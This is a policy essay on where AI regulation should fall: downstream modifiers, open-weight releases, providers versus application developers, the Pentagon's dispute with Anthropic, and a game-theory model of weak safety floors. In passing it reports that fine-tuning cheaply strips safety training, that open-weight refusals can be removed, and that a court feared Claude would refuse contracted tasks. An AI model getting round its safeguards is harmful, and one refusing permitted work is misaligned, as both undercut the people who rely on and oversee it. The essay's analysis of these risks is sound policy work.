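### When downstream developers change the model

A downstream developer can also undo a repair by modifying the model. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine this problem for lawmakers in the EU and the UK. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's foundation model, which can include adding software around it.

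Modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training at fairly low cost and left most of its abilities intact. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data has also made models less safe, so a software company that only wanted better summaries could weaken a protection without noticing.

Other modifications add capability. Davidson and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, measured this by estimating how much more training computation a provider would have needed to get the same improvement on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Most of the techniques they studied improved results as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have, and for many the equivalent increase was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

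These figures are a problem for laws that base duties on the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a provider trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's presumption of systemic risk at 10²⁵. A modification equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation would make it perform on the benchmark like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the modification took 1% of the original computation, it would be far below the Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. Unless the Commission designated the model, neither the provider nor the modifier would have the duties that come with systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a similar point about safeguards, arguing that the most dangerous changes need very little computation.

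But a higher benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model is more dangerous. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They suggest this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification. For example, modified image models have made more realistic deepfakes possible, but the researchers do not know whether particular abusive images came from those models.

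They compare three ways lawmakers could respond. One is to regulate downstream developers directly, by making them register, document their changes or avoid certain kinds of training data. Regulators could then act against the company that made the dangerous change, and careful developers would know their legal duties. But there are thousands of these developers, and the cost of compliance would be hardest for small ones to bear. Many developers also lack the access to the model they would need to find or fix a problem.

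The law could instead put duties on providers. Besides restricting some changes, they could check who their customers are, monitor how customers change the model, and leave a safety margin in their own assessments for improvements that others might make. Many providers already do some of this, and the law would cover no additional companies. But the regulator might have no power over a downstream developer that made a harmful change. A provider could exploit the same gap by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbade the provider to do itself. Providers might also ban useful modifications or store large amounts of customers' data to avoid risk.

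The third option is to pass no new regulation for these risks and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. This would put the least burden on developers. But small firms might ignore the guidance, and an injured person might struggle to prove which company was careless. Courts also tend to develop tort law slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both model providers and downstream developers. When lawmakers regulate providers, the rules should require providers to consider how their models are likely to be modified and to guard against dangerous modifications where they can. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models, and should regulate some downstream developers if the other measures prove inadequate.

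Those later rules would apply only to a developer who modified a model the law already covered, and who either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

This test would spare most ordinary businesses. It would probably also spare a company that weakened a model's safeguards by accident, unless the provider had warned it of the risk. The proposal therefore still relies on providers to work out which modifications are dangerous and to tell their customers.

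### Open-weight models

Provider duties are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because the provider can no longer monitor their use or cut off access. It also cannot withdraw downloaded copies, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out. The provider can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. The model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often remove that training easily.

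Most duties on the provider of an open model therefore have to apply before release. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed. A government test can inform the decision to release a model, but it cannot prevent the release unless some authority has the power to act on the result.

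Rules for closed models may also keep a capability behind safeguards for only a limited time. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If this continues, a capability that a closed provider keeps behind safeguards could be available without them within the year. AISI cautions that one cannot predict from these figures whether open models will match the more recent jump in ability with Mythos Preview. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners set out to do.

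Many companies oppose restrictions on open models. In July 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many others signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer cannot control a model's weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more people look for faults.

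Anthropic did not sign. It responded that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals from doing so. But it doubts that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence could take years. Anthropic wants the same mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that these would have to be global, and so include China, to be effective.

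Gomes warns that restricting open models without a supervised alternative could push people towards services and equipment that regulators cannot see. Much of his evidence comes from related problems, such as chip smuggling and employees using banned chatbots, so it shows that people evade controls but not how many would evade this one. He also notes that closed models share part of open models' weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them.

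Even if every model were tested before release, someone would still have to decide which results should prevent publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes several levels of openness, chosen according to how safe the developer can show the model to be. For an open model, that assessment would have to cover what others could modify it to do, because the provider cannot recall the model once it is released.

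### Whether provider duties entrench a few companies

Companies with lawyers and safety teams may benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Howard thinks licences would be especially harmful, because a newcomer would need permission to build a model that matches those of established companies. Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could concentrate power and that companies could gain too much influence over their regulator. They want governments to act against abuses of market power and to support wide access to low-risk AI.

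Anthropic faces this suspicion too. When it published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule's details. The framework's size limits, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, would give newcomers some protection by exempting most start-ups, but they could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

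Placing no duties on providers could also favour large companies. During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticised a proposal by France, Germany and Italy to let providers regulate themselves. Its *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argues that self-regulation would have put the Act's burden mainly on smaller businesses, while the few large companies that made the models would have had the least supervision.

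Howard also objects that if safety rules lead providers to offer powerful models only through restricted services, the people inside those companies will be able to do things with the models that nobody else can. Size thresholds do not address this objection. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. By October 2026 it had set up three tiers of access for security professionals, but it still decided who qualified. A legislature could give that decision to a public body or set rules for it, which would reduce the provider's power without requiring it to publish the weights.

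## The argument for putting duties on applications

Supporters of duties on application developers and deployers point out that a public body that decided who could use a powerful model would still know little about what those people did with it. They argue that the harm an output does depends on circumstances the model has no information about, and that regulators of medicine, finance and other fields already know those circumstances. They add that AI systems increasingly get their abilities from outside the model, and that whoever bears the consequences of a decision should have authority over it.

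### Harm that depends on context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people can rarely judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how it will be used. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. In their small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive messages tailored to a particular person. Such a message might mention only an urgent project deadline and an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

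The same problem comes up in biology and politics. A would-be bioterrorist mostly needs to ask general questions about bioengineering, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist could not help legitimate bioengineers either. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. None of these users has to bypass the model's safeguards, so stronger safeguards would not stop them.

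Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use the outputs. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. Their essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as well, but they withdrew that example because a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, but they find it hard to justify a model refusing to write any emails. A provider can therefore make up for missing context with a blanket refusal, as long as few people lose much by it.

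That concession matters most for the most dangerous abilities. A request to find a security flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker, but most people never need to make one. The public therefore lost far less when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release than it would have if models were banned from writing emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues more broadly that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting.

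Narayanan and Kapoor also write mainly about misuse. They exclude cases where people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice, and think it makes sense to study the models in those cases. The summary that described a severe heart condition as moderate is closer to those cases than to misuse. Context still matters, because the danger depends on whether a doctor also reads the cardiology note.

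In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason not to rely on providers to deal with misuse. If a provider finds that its model produces dangerous text, it can train the model to stop. But if it uses the model to build the best hacking system it can and the system works, it may have no way to prevent others from building one too. It would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that attackers could use, so it has an incentive not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to lead this testing, mainly to warn defenders early.

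### Regulators who already know the uses

Regulators oversaw hospitals, banks and employers long before these organizations used AI. A health inspector can visit a ward, see whether doctors check AI-written summaries, and compare the tool with how staff worked before. An agency that supervised only model providers would have to learn all this separately for every field. Companies that offer AI products also often have legal duties already. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites laws on product liability, negligence, data protection and consumer protection, and sector-specific rules.

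Several governments also address their AI guidance largely to the organisations that use AI. Zexun Wang compares five jurisdictions in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology encourages each organisation to plan around its own needs and tolerance for risk. Japan's guidelines are for businesses that use AI, and Singapore's framework holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy. Canada's code covers both developers and managers of AI systems, while the EU puts more weight on providers. Outside the EU, though, this guidance is largely voluntary, so it indicates who governments expect to act but gives regulators little power to compel them.

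A regulator that knows a field may also lack power over some of the tools used in it. The notes tool can fall outside both the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law, even though the EU and Colorado both have health authorities.

### Capability from outside the model

Testing a model before release is most useful if the results predict what people will later be able to do with it. Goemans and colleagues, nine of whom work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that such predictions are becoming harder. They use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that do not come from a model's initial training or the standard training that follows, and divide them into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

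Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power when it is used, for instance to let it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A technique that uses extra computation on each problem brought a small version of the Qwen3 model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A tester has a limited budget, and a later user may spend far more on a single problem. Extra computation also narrows the gap between closed and open models, so an attacker may be able to use an open model instead of defeating a closed model's safeguards.

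Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it for cyber espionage. A provider can try some of these designs before release but cannot anticipate all of them, and anyone can copy a design once people know how it works.

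Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers do not have. A government might connect a model to secret records of software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or military hardware. Outside testers cannot measure what a model could do with classified data they have never seen. Goemans and colleagues give no measured example involving secret assets and accept that the size of the effect is hard to estimate, but they cite research in which specialised data improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Few organisations hold such assets, so asset gain concerns fewer users than the other gains do.

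Other changes could make early tests less reliable in future. If a model kept learning after release, for instance, it might gradually lose its safety training, or a malicious user might feed it data that made it unsafe.

None of this justifies the same duties for every application. Goemans and colleagues argue that most products built on foundation models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that holding their makers to the standards of a leading AI lab may be neither feasible nor useful. They would expect more from the few companies whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model, particularly in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. Those companies could run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, as many providers do.

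Providers could also change what they test for. Finding the most a model could ever do is becoming impractical, so a provider could instead estimate what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. The provider would then treat a criminal with a rented server and a state with a hundred engineers as separate threats.

The underlying model still matters a great deal. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep, came from models at or near the frontier. Canvas Medical's tests of its clinical-notes tool also suggest that the model matters. Google DeepMind is a provider and would benefit if the law moved some of its duties to its customers, but the paper recommends keeping the duties on the model and adding others elsewhere.

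### Components between the model and the user

An application can also change how safe a model is without making it more capable. Neumann and Singh sort the components that do this into five kinds:

- Some add information or abilities, such as a retrieval step or access to tools.
- Some change how the model handles a request, such as a system prompt or fine-tuning.
- Some bring in facts about the user, such as past conversations and preferences.
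- Some remove or block content, such as safety filters and moderation services.
- Some change how the answer looks, such as templates and formatting rules.

These components can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another's effects. In the notes tool, the retrieval step might leave out an old cardiology report, the system prompt might instruct the model to be brief, and the template might have no space for uncertainty. Each choice could be reasonable on its own, but together they might give a doctor a short, confident summary that lacks the most important fact, an error that a test of the model alone would not find.

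Neumann and Singh surveyed research on testing language models and found two main approaches. Some researchers test the model, or change one component and keep the rest the same. Others test a finished application, usually without examining how its parts interact. Both can miss problems that arise only from a particular combination of components. These problems are harder to catch in agents, which can choose their tools as they work and may choose a combination nobody has tested.

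The paper is conceptual and includes no new experiments, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much each component matters or how often combinations cause harm. Its argument does support a duty to test the whole application in the setting where people will use it.

### Authority and consequences

Wang, whose paper lists the Toronto company Ond Holdings as the affiliation, contrasts two views of who should have the final say over an AI system's actions. Under provider sovereignty, the company that makes the model has special authority because it knows the model's abilities and dangers best. Under deployer sovereignty, the organisation that authorises a high-impact action and answers for it has the final say.

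For example, suppose a company's agent is about to send confidential documents to an outside law firm. The provider might be able to tell that the documents are sensitive, but only the company knows whether it has approved that firm, whether the account is the right one and who has to agree to the transfer. Likewise, when an agent changes a payment system, the provider sees a command, while the company knows whether a mistake would stop all its sales.

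Wang scores the two views on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it means | Provider sovereignty | Deployer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Those with authority bear the results of using it | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Decisions take account of local facts | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Controls still work across different suppliers' software | Weak | Strong |
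| Evidentiary closure | Records show who approved an action and what happened | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Those in charge can spot new dangers in a model early | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Power does not gather in a few companies | Weak | Strong |

Wang assigned these scores by judgment, not measurement. The paper also promotes Wang's related product concept, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, in which each action carries a certificate recording its approval and outcome. Portability across software and good records are two of the concept's main selling points, so criteria based on them unsurprisingly favour deployers. Wang admits that closeness to the concept could bias the analysis.

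Wang's conclusion is more moderate than the scores might suggest. The provider, or another authority upstream, would decide whether to release a dangerous capability or give it access to dangerous tools. The deployer would decide whether a particular action may go ahead, and both would have control where an action raises both kinds of risk. This division can work without anyone adopting Wang's concept, and it fits the evidence better than giving either company all the authority.

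Wang also cites an IBM survey from June 2026, in which two-thirds of chief information and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That is a reason to give deployers more control, but it could equally be a reason to give providers more of the liability.

A bigger difficulty is that deployers often do not bear the worst consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses some business, while the applicant may lose a home. A patient injured by a hospital's mistake still has the injury even if the hospital has to pay for it. Deployers have a strong reason to take care only if the law makes them answer for the harm they do to others. The argument from consequences therefore supports giving deployers duties as well as authority.

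### Faults and misuse that application duties miss

An application developer usually cannot see or repair a fault in the model, although it can add a filter, switch to another model or decide not to sell the product. Neumann and Singh cite research suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change than that of smaller ones, so prompts and filters may have limited effect. If the law holds application developers responsible for faults in the model, it also needs to make providers disclose what they know. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers should explain what their tests were for and what the tests did not cover.

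The large number of application developers is another problem. Goemans and colleagues concede that it would be hard even to identify the few that add dangerous capabilities. Sector regulators can share the work, and laws such as Colorado's reduce it by covering only certain decisions. But someone still has to find the small company with an unusually capable hacking agent, and that company may not be in any regulated sector.

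Application duties also do little to stop criminals, who can use a general chatbot or write a private program that sends requests to a provider. Narayanan and Kapoor propose protecting the places where attacks happen, though they admit that this puts a large burden on the rest of society. For example, even people who never use AI now have to be more careful about believing realistic videos.

Another option is to put duties on whoever hosts a model. Narayanan and Kapoor think hosts should have to monitor and report misuse, because it is easier to recognise a criminal from hundreds of requests than to train a model to judge each request alone. Goemans and colleagues consider similar checks by cloud companies, which could look for suspicious content or sudden increases in computation. They doubt that checks on this scale would be legally and commercially viable, especially when customers rent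 hardware to run their own models. Neither approach would catch someone running an open model at home.

For biological weapons, a check can come later in the process. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers with robust screening. Such a supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used a model, or which one. But the requirement covers only federally funded researchers, and many kinds of attack involve no supplier that could make such a check.

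### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most arguments for application duties assume that someone can supervise the deployer. In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit what the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), one of the world's most powerful deployers, could do with Claude.

According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department of War began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026) reported in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that officials had threatened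 to stop using Claude, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry.

The talks failed, and on 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

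The government's case is much like Wang's argument for deployers. The military knows the circumstances of an operation, and an elected government answers for it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that suppliers create operational uncertainty when they keep control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much wider than the two Anthropic describes.

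Anthropic accepts that the military should make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei says the two limits concern broad areas of use and do not interfere with those decisions. He also argues that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

Wang's division of authority does not settle who should decide whether to ban autonomous weapons. Wang would let the provider decide which dangerous tools a model may control and the deployer decide what a military may do in a lawful operation, and a ban could count as either kind of decision.

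The two limits also raise different issues. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly a question about the model, and a provider has special knowledge of that. Mass surveillance is more a question about the rights of people who are neither the provider nor the deployer. They would bear the main consequences, so the argument from consequences does not favour the Pentagon here. But nobody elected Anthropic to represent them, and a legislature could protect them more reliably with a law that applied whichever company's model the government used.

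The government made the designation under two statutes, and the courts have disagreed about it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government on one statute and found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. A provider's limits therefore restrain a deployer only while the deployer wants that provider's model and cannot get similar abilities elsewhere on easier terms.

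On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract.

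Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had allegedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Nearly every provider trains its own models and can update them, so the same reasoning could apply to many other suppliers.

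Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News story. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor.

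The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

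## How a safety rule on one company changes what the other does

People who argue for regulating one layer or the other mostly assume that a rule for one company won't change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) drop that assumption in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose, and find that a weak safety rule that applies only to application developers can make products less safe than no rule. The provider knows that the developer must meet the rule, so it does less safety work itself.

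In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the ingredients anyway.

### The game

There are two players, a provider and an application developer, and they move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a safety floor, a minimum level of safety, for the provider's model, for the finished product, or for both.
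2. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The developer sees what the provider has done and adds investment of its own, or stays out. It can add safety but cannot remove any.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its performance and safety, and the two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Each company tries to maximize its payoff, which is its share of the revenue minus what it spent. If either stays out, both get nothing. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the level of investment quadruples its cost, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Safety investment includes research into unsafe uses, filters, and training that prevents harmful outputs.

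The provider moves first, but it can work out how the developer will respond to any move. Solving the game therefore starts with the developer's choice and works backwards to the provider's.

### A worked example

The effect already appears in a simpler version with safety as the only investment. Set every cost and revenue constant to 1 and split the revenue equally. If *p* is the provider's investment and *s* is the safety of the finished product, the payoffs are:

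- Provider: 0.5*s* − *p*²
- Developer: 0.5*s* − (*s* − *p*)²

Without any rules, an extra unit of safety earns the developer 0.5, and its cost rises with each unit the developer has already added. The developer stops at 0.25, where the cost of adding more would exceed the revenue, whatever the provider did. The provider faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs).

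Now suppose the law requires the developer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reached. The provider can now invest nothing and leave the developer to supply all 0.49. The developer would earn 0.245 and spend 0.2401, leaving it 0.0049. That is slightly better than leaving the market, so it complies. Investing nothing gets the provider 0.245, compared with 0.1875 before, so it cuts its investment to zero, and final safety falls to 0.49.

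By the same reasoning, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety from 0.5 to the floor. A provider that invests nothing gets half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. The developer will do all the work itself as long as half the floor is at least the square of the floor, which is true up to 0.5. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where safety falls by a quarter and the developer's payoff drops to about 0.047. Floors below 0.375 change nothing.

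Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. It can also happen when both companies must meet a safety floor, if the provider's floor is low enough. It can't happen when the rule applies only to the provider.

The width of the range depends on how the companies share revenue. If the provider kept only a fifth, safety without regulation would still be 0.5, but only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire, because the provider would have less to gain from the developer's work.

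### Floors on both companies

The same equations show what happens under other rules:

| Floor on provider | Floor on finished product | Provider invests | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
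| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. They wouldn't do this voluntarily, because if the provider invested 0.5 without a rule, the developer would still add only 0.25, since it gains nothing by adding more. The provider would then earn 0.125, as in the third row, less than the 0.1875 it started with. A promise from the developer to add more wouldn't help, because the developer would do better by breaking it once the provider had invested.

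The law can make that promise credible. Each company can invest more because it knows the other must too. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation in this role as a commitment device. This commitment is one reason, besides public relations or keeping out rivals, why a company might ask for rules that bind it.

In the fourth row, a floor of 1 on the developer alone also doubles safety, which complicates any conclusion that lawmakers must regulate providers. The provider invests 0.293, just enough to keep the developer in the market, and takes all the profit, so in practice a small unexpected cost would drive the developer out. But the result is an argument against lax rules for developers, and a strict rule for developers alone could still make products safer.

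### What the theorems cover

In the full game, companies invest in performance as well as safety, and investing in one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems for games with quadratic costs.

According to the first, if both companies would invest in both performance and safety without rules, some floor on the developer alone will backfire. The condition fails when safety work makes performance much more expensive, since companies may then invest in only one of the two. If they already put nothing into safety, a floor cannot make it lower. As printed, the theorem sets the harmful floor just below the provider's unregulated investment. This looks like a slip, because the developer in the example above adds 0.25 anyway, so a floor just below 0.25 would have no effect. The argument works for a floor just below the finished product's unregulated safety.

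The second theorem concerns minimum safety levels for both companies, each set slightly above what that company's stage would reach without rules. Some pair of these minimums raises safety and both companies' payoffs, provided that performance and safety do not interact too strongly in either direction. If investing in performance or safety makes the other very cheap, the companies may already have enough reason to do both, and the extra requirements may not increase their payoffs.

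These theorems establish that harmful and helpful floors exist, but not how common either is. To explore this, Laufer and colleagues solved the game for 105,651 combinations of floors, with one developer and an equal split of revenue, and found a region of harmful floors and a region of helpful ones. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose the split after learning the rules but before investing, using three ways of reaching a bargain. Some floors still backfired, but these fell in a narrow range and had modest effects on safety, while a wider set benefited both companies.

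Another simulation has one provider and three developers, which could be serving hospitals, law firms and financial companies, each with its own costs and preferred mix of performance and safety. When the same safety floor applied to the three developers but not the provider, all three products became less safe than with no rules. A floor on the provider alone made all three slightly safer. Floors on everyone kept that improvement and also raised the safety of the least safe product. The paper presents this as an illustration, with numbers that do not come from real companies.

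### What the game leaves out

In the game, safety is a single number, so the developer can replace whatever safety the provider leaves out. Real safety work is less interchangeable. The company that makes a tool for summarising doctors' notes can test summaries and add filters, but Laufer himself points out in Fast Company Middle East that it cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the model. A provider that cut back on safety could therefore do more harm than in the game, because nobody could make up the loss. But providers might also be less likely to cut back, because they would lose business if developers could not meet the standard without a well-made model.

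What the regulator measures also matters. The game's floor applies to the total safety of the finished product. A real rule might only require the developer to complete an assessment or keep records, and then even full compliance would not guarantee that the product meets the floor.

This analysis assumes that the developer sees exactly how much safety the provider has supplied, and that the provider can predict how the developer will respond. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which no company has a complete picture and users may be unaware of limitations found further up. If the developer doesn't notice that the provider has cut back on safety, it won't fill the gap, and the product could fall below the safety floor while everyone believes it complies.

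In the game, buyers also reward safety, so revenue rises with it. If customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, companies may invest little in safety without rules, leaving less investment for a lax rule to reduce.

The model assumes that penalties are certain, so the developer always meets the floor or leaves. Suppose instead that the developer might ignore a floor of 0.49 and add its usual 0.25. A provider that invested nothing would then get 0.125 if the developer ignored the rule and 0.245 if it complied. The provider does better by investing nothing only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above about 52%. Poor enforcement therefore makes the provider less likely to cut back. But if the provider still invests nothing and the developer ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25, half its original level.

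In the game, a safety floor can backfire only if it is weak, meaning at or below the level of safety the companies would reach without it. Any product that reaches the market has to meet the floor, so a floor above that level can't make it less safe. A high enough floor can stop the product from being made at all, which in the example happens above 2 if only the developer has a floor. To avoid setting a floor that backfires, a regulator would need some idea of how safe products would be without the rule, which is hard to know for a new technology. A standard copied from common industry practice could easily be weak in this sense.

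### Which laws resemble the game

The game does not measure the effect of any existing law. The closest match would be a law that set a minimum safety level for finished products, at roughly the level the market already delivered, and put no comparable duty on providers.

Colorado's new law is a poor match for a safety floor on the application alone, since it mostly requires notices, explanations and human review. California's and New York's frontier laws bind the provider, and in the game a floor on the provider alone does not backfire. The EU's high-risk rules will come closer once they apply, because they require applications to be suitably accurate and secure. If a model is below the EU's systemic-risk tier, its provider mostly has to supply documents and information, which is much less than a safety floor. If the model is in that tier, the provider must also reduce risks, so the law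 covers both companies, though not necessarily for the same risks.

Laws about particular uses raise another problem, because the provider sells the same model to companies the law does not cover. Laufer and colleagues do not work through this case, but the result follows from their equations. In the worked example with three identical developers and no rules, the provider invests 0.75, since its work earns revenue from three products, and each product reaches a safety of 1. If a law sets a safety floor between 0.875 and 1 for one developer, the provider cuts its investment to 0.5. The regulated product's safety then falls to the floor, and the safety of the two unregulated products falls to 0.75.

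So a lax rule for medical software could, in principle, make a legal research tool less safe. The effect shrinks as the number of customers grows. With ten developers, one of them subject to a safety floor in the harmful range, the safety of the other nine developers' products falls by about 9%, compared with 25% for the unregulated products above. A provider with thousands of customers would have little reason to change a general model because of a rule for one of them. It would have more reason if the rule covered most of its revenue, or if the work it could drop was specific to one field, such as medical safety testing.

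### A rival model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing firms, and finds that minimum safety levels raise investment in safety rather than backfiring, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms. For example, several travel agencies might use the same model for their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for access to a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest even though it bears none of the losses from accidents.

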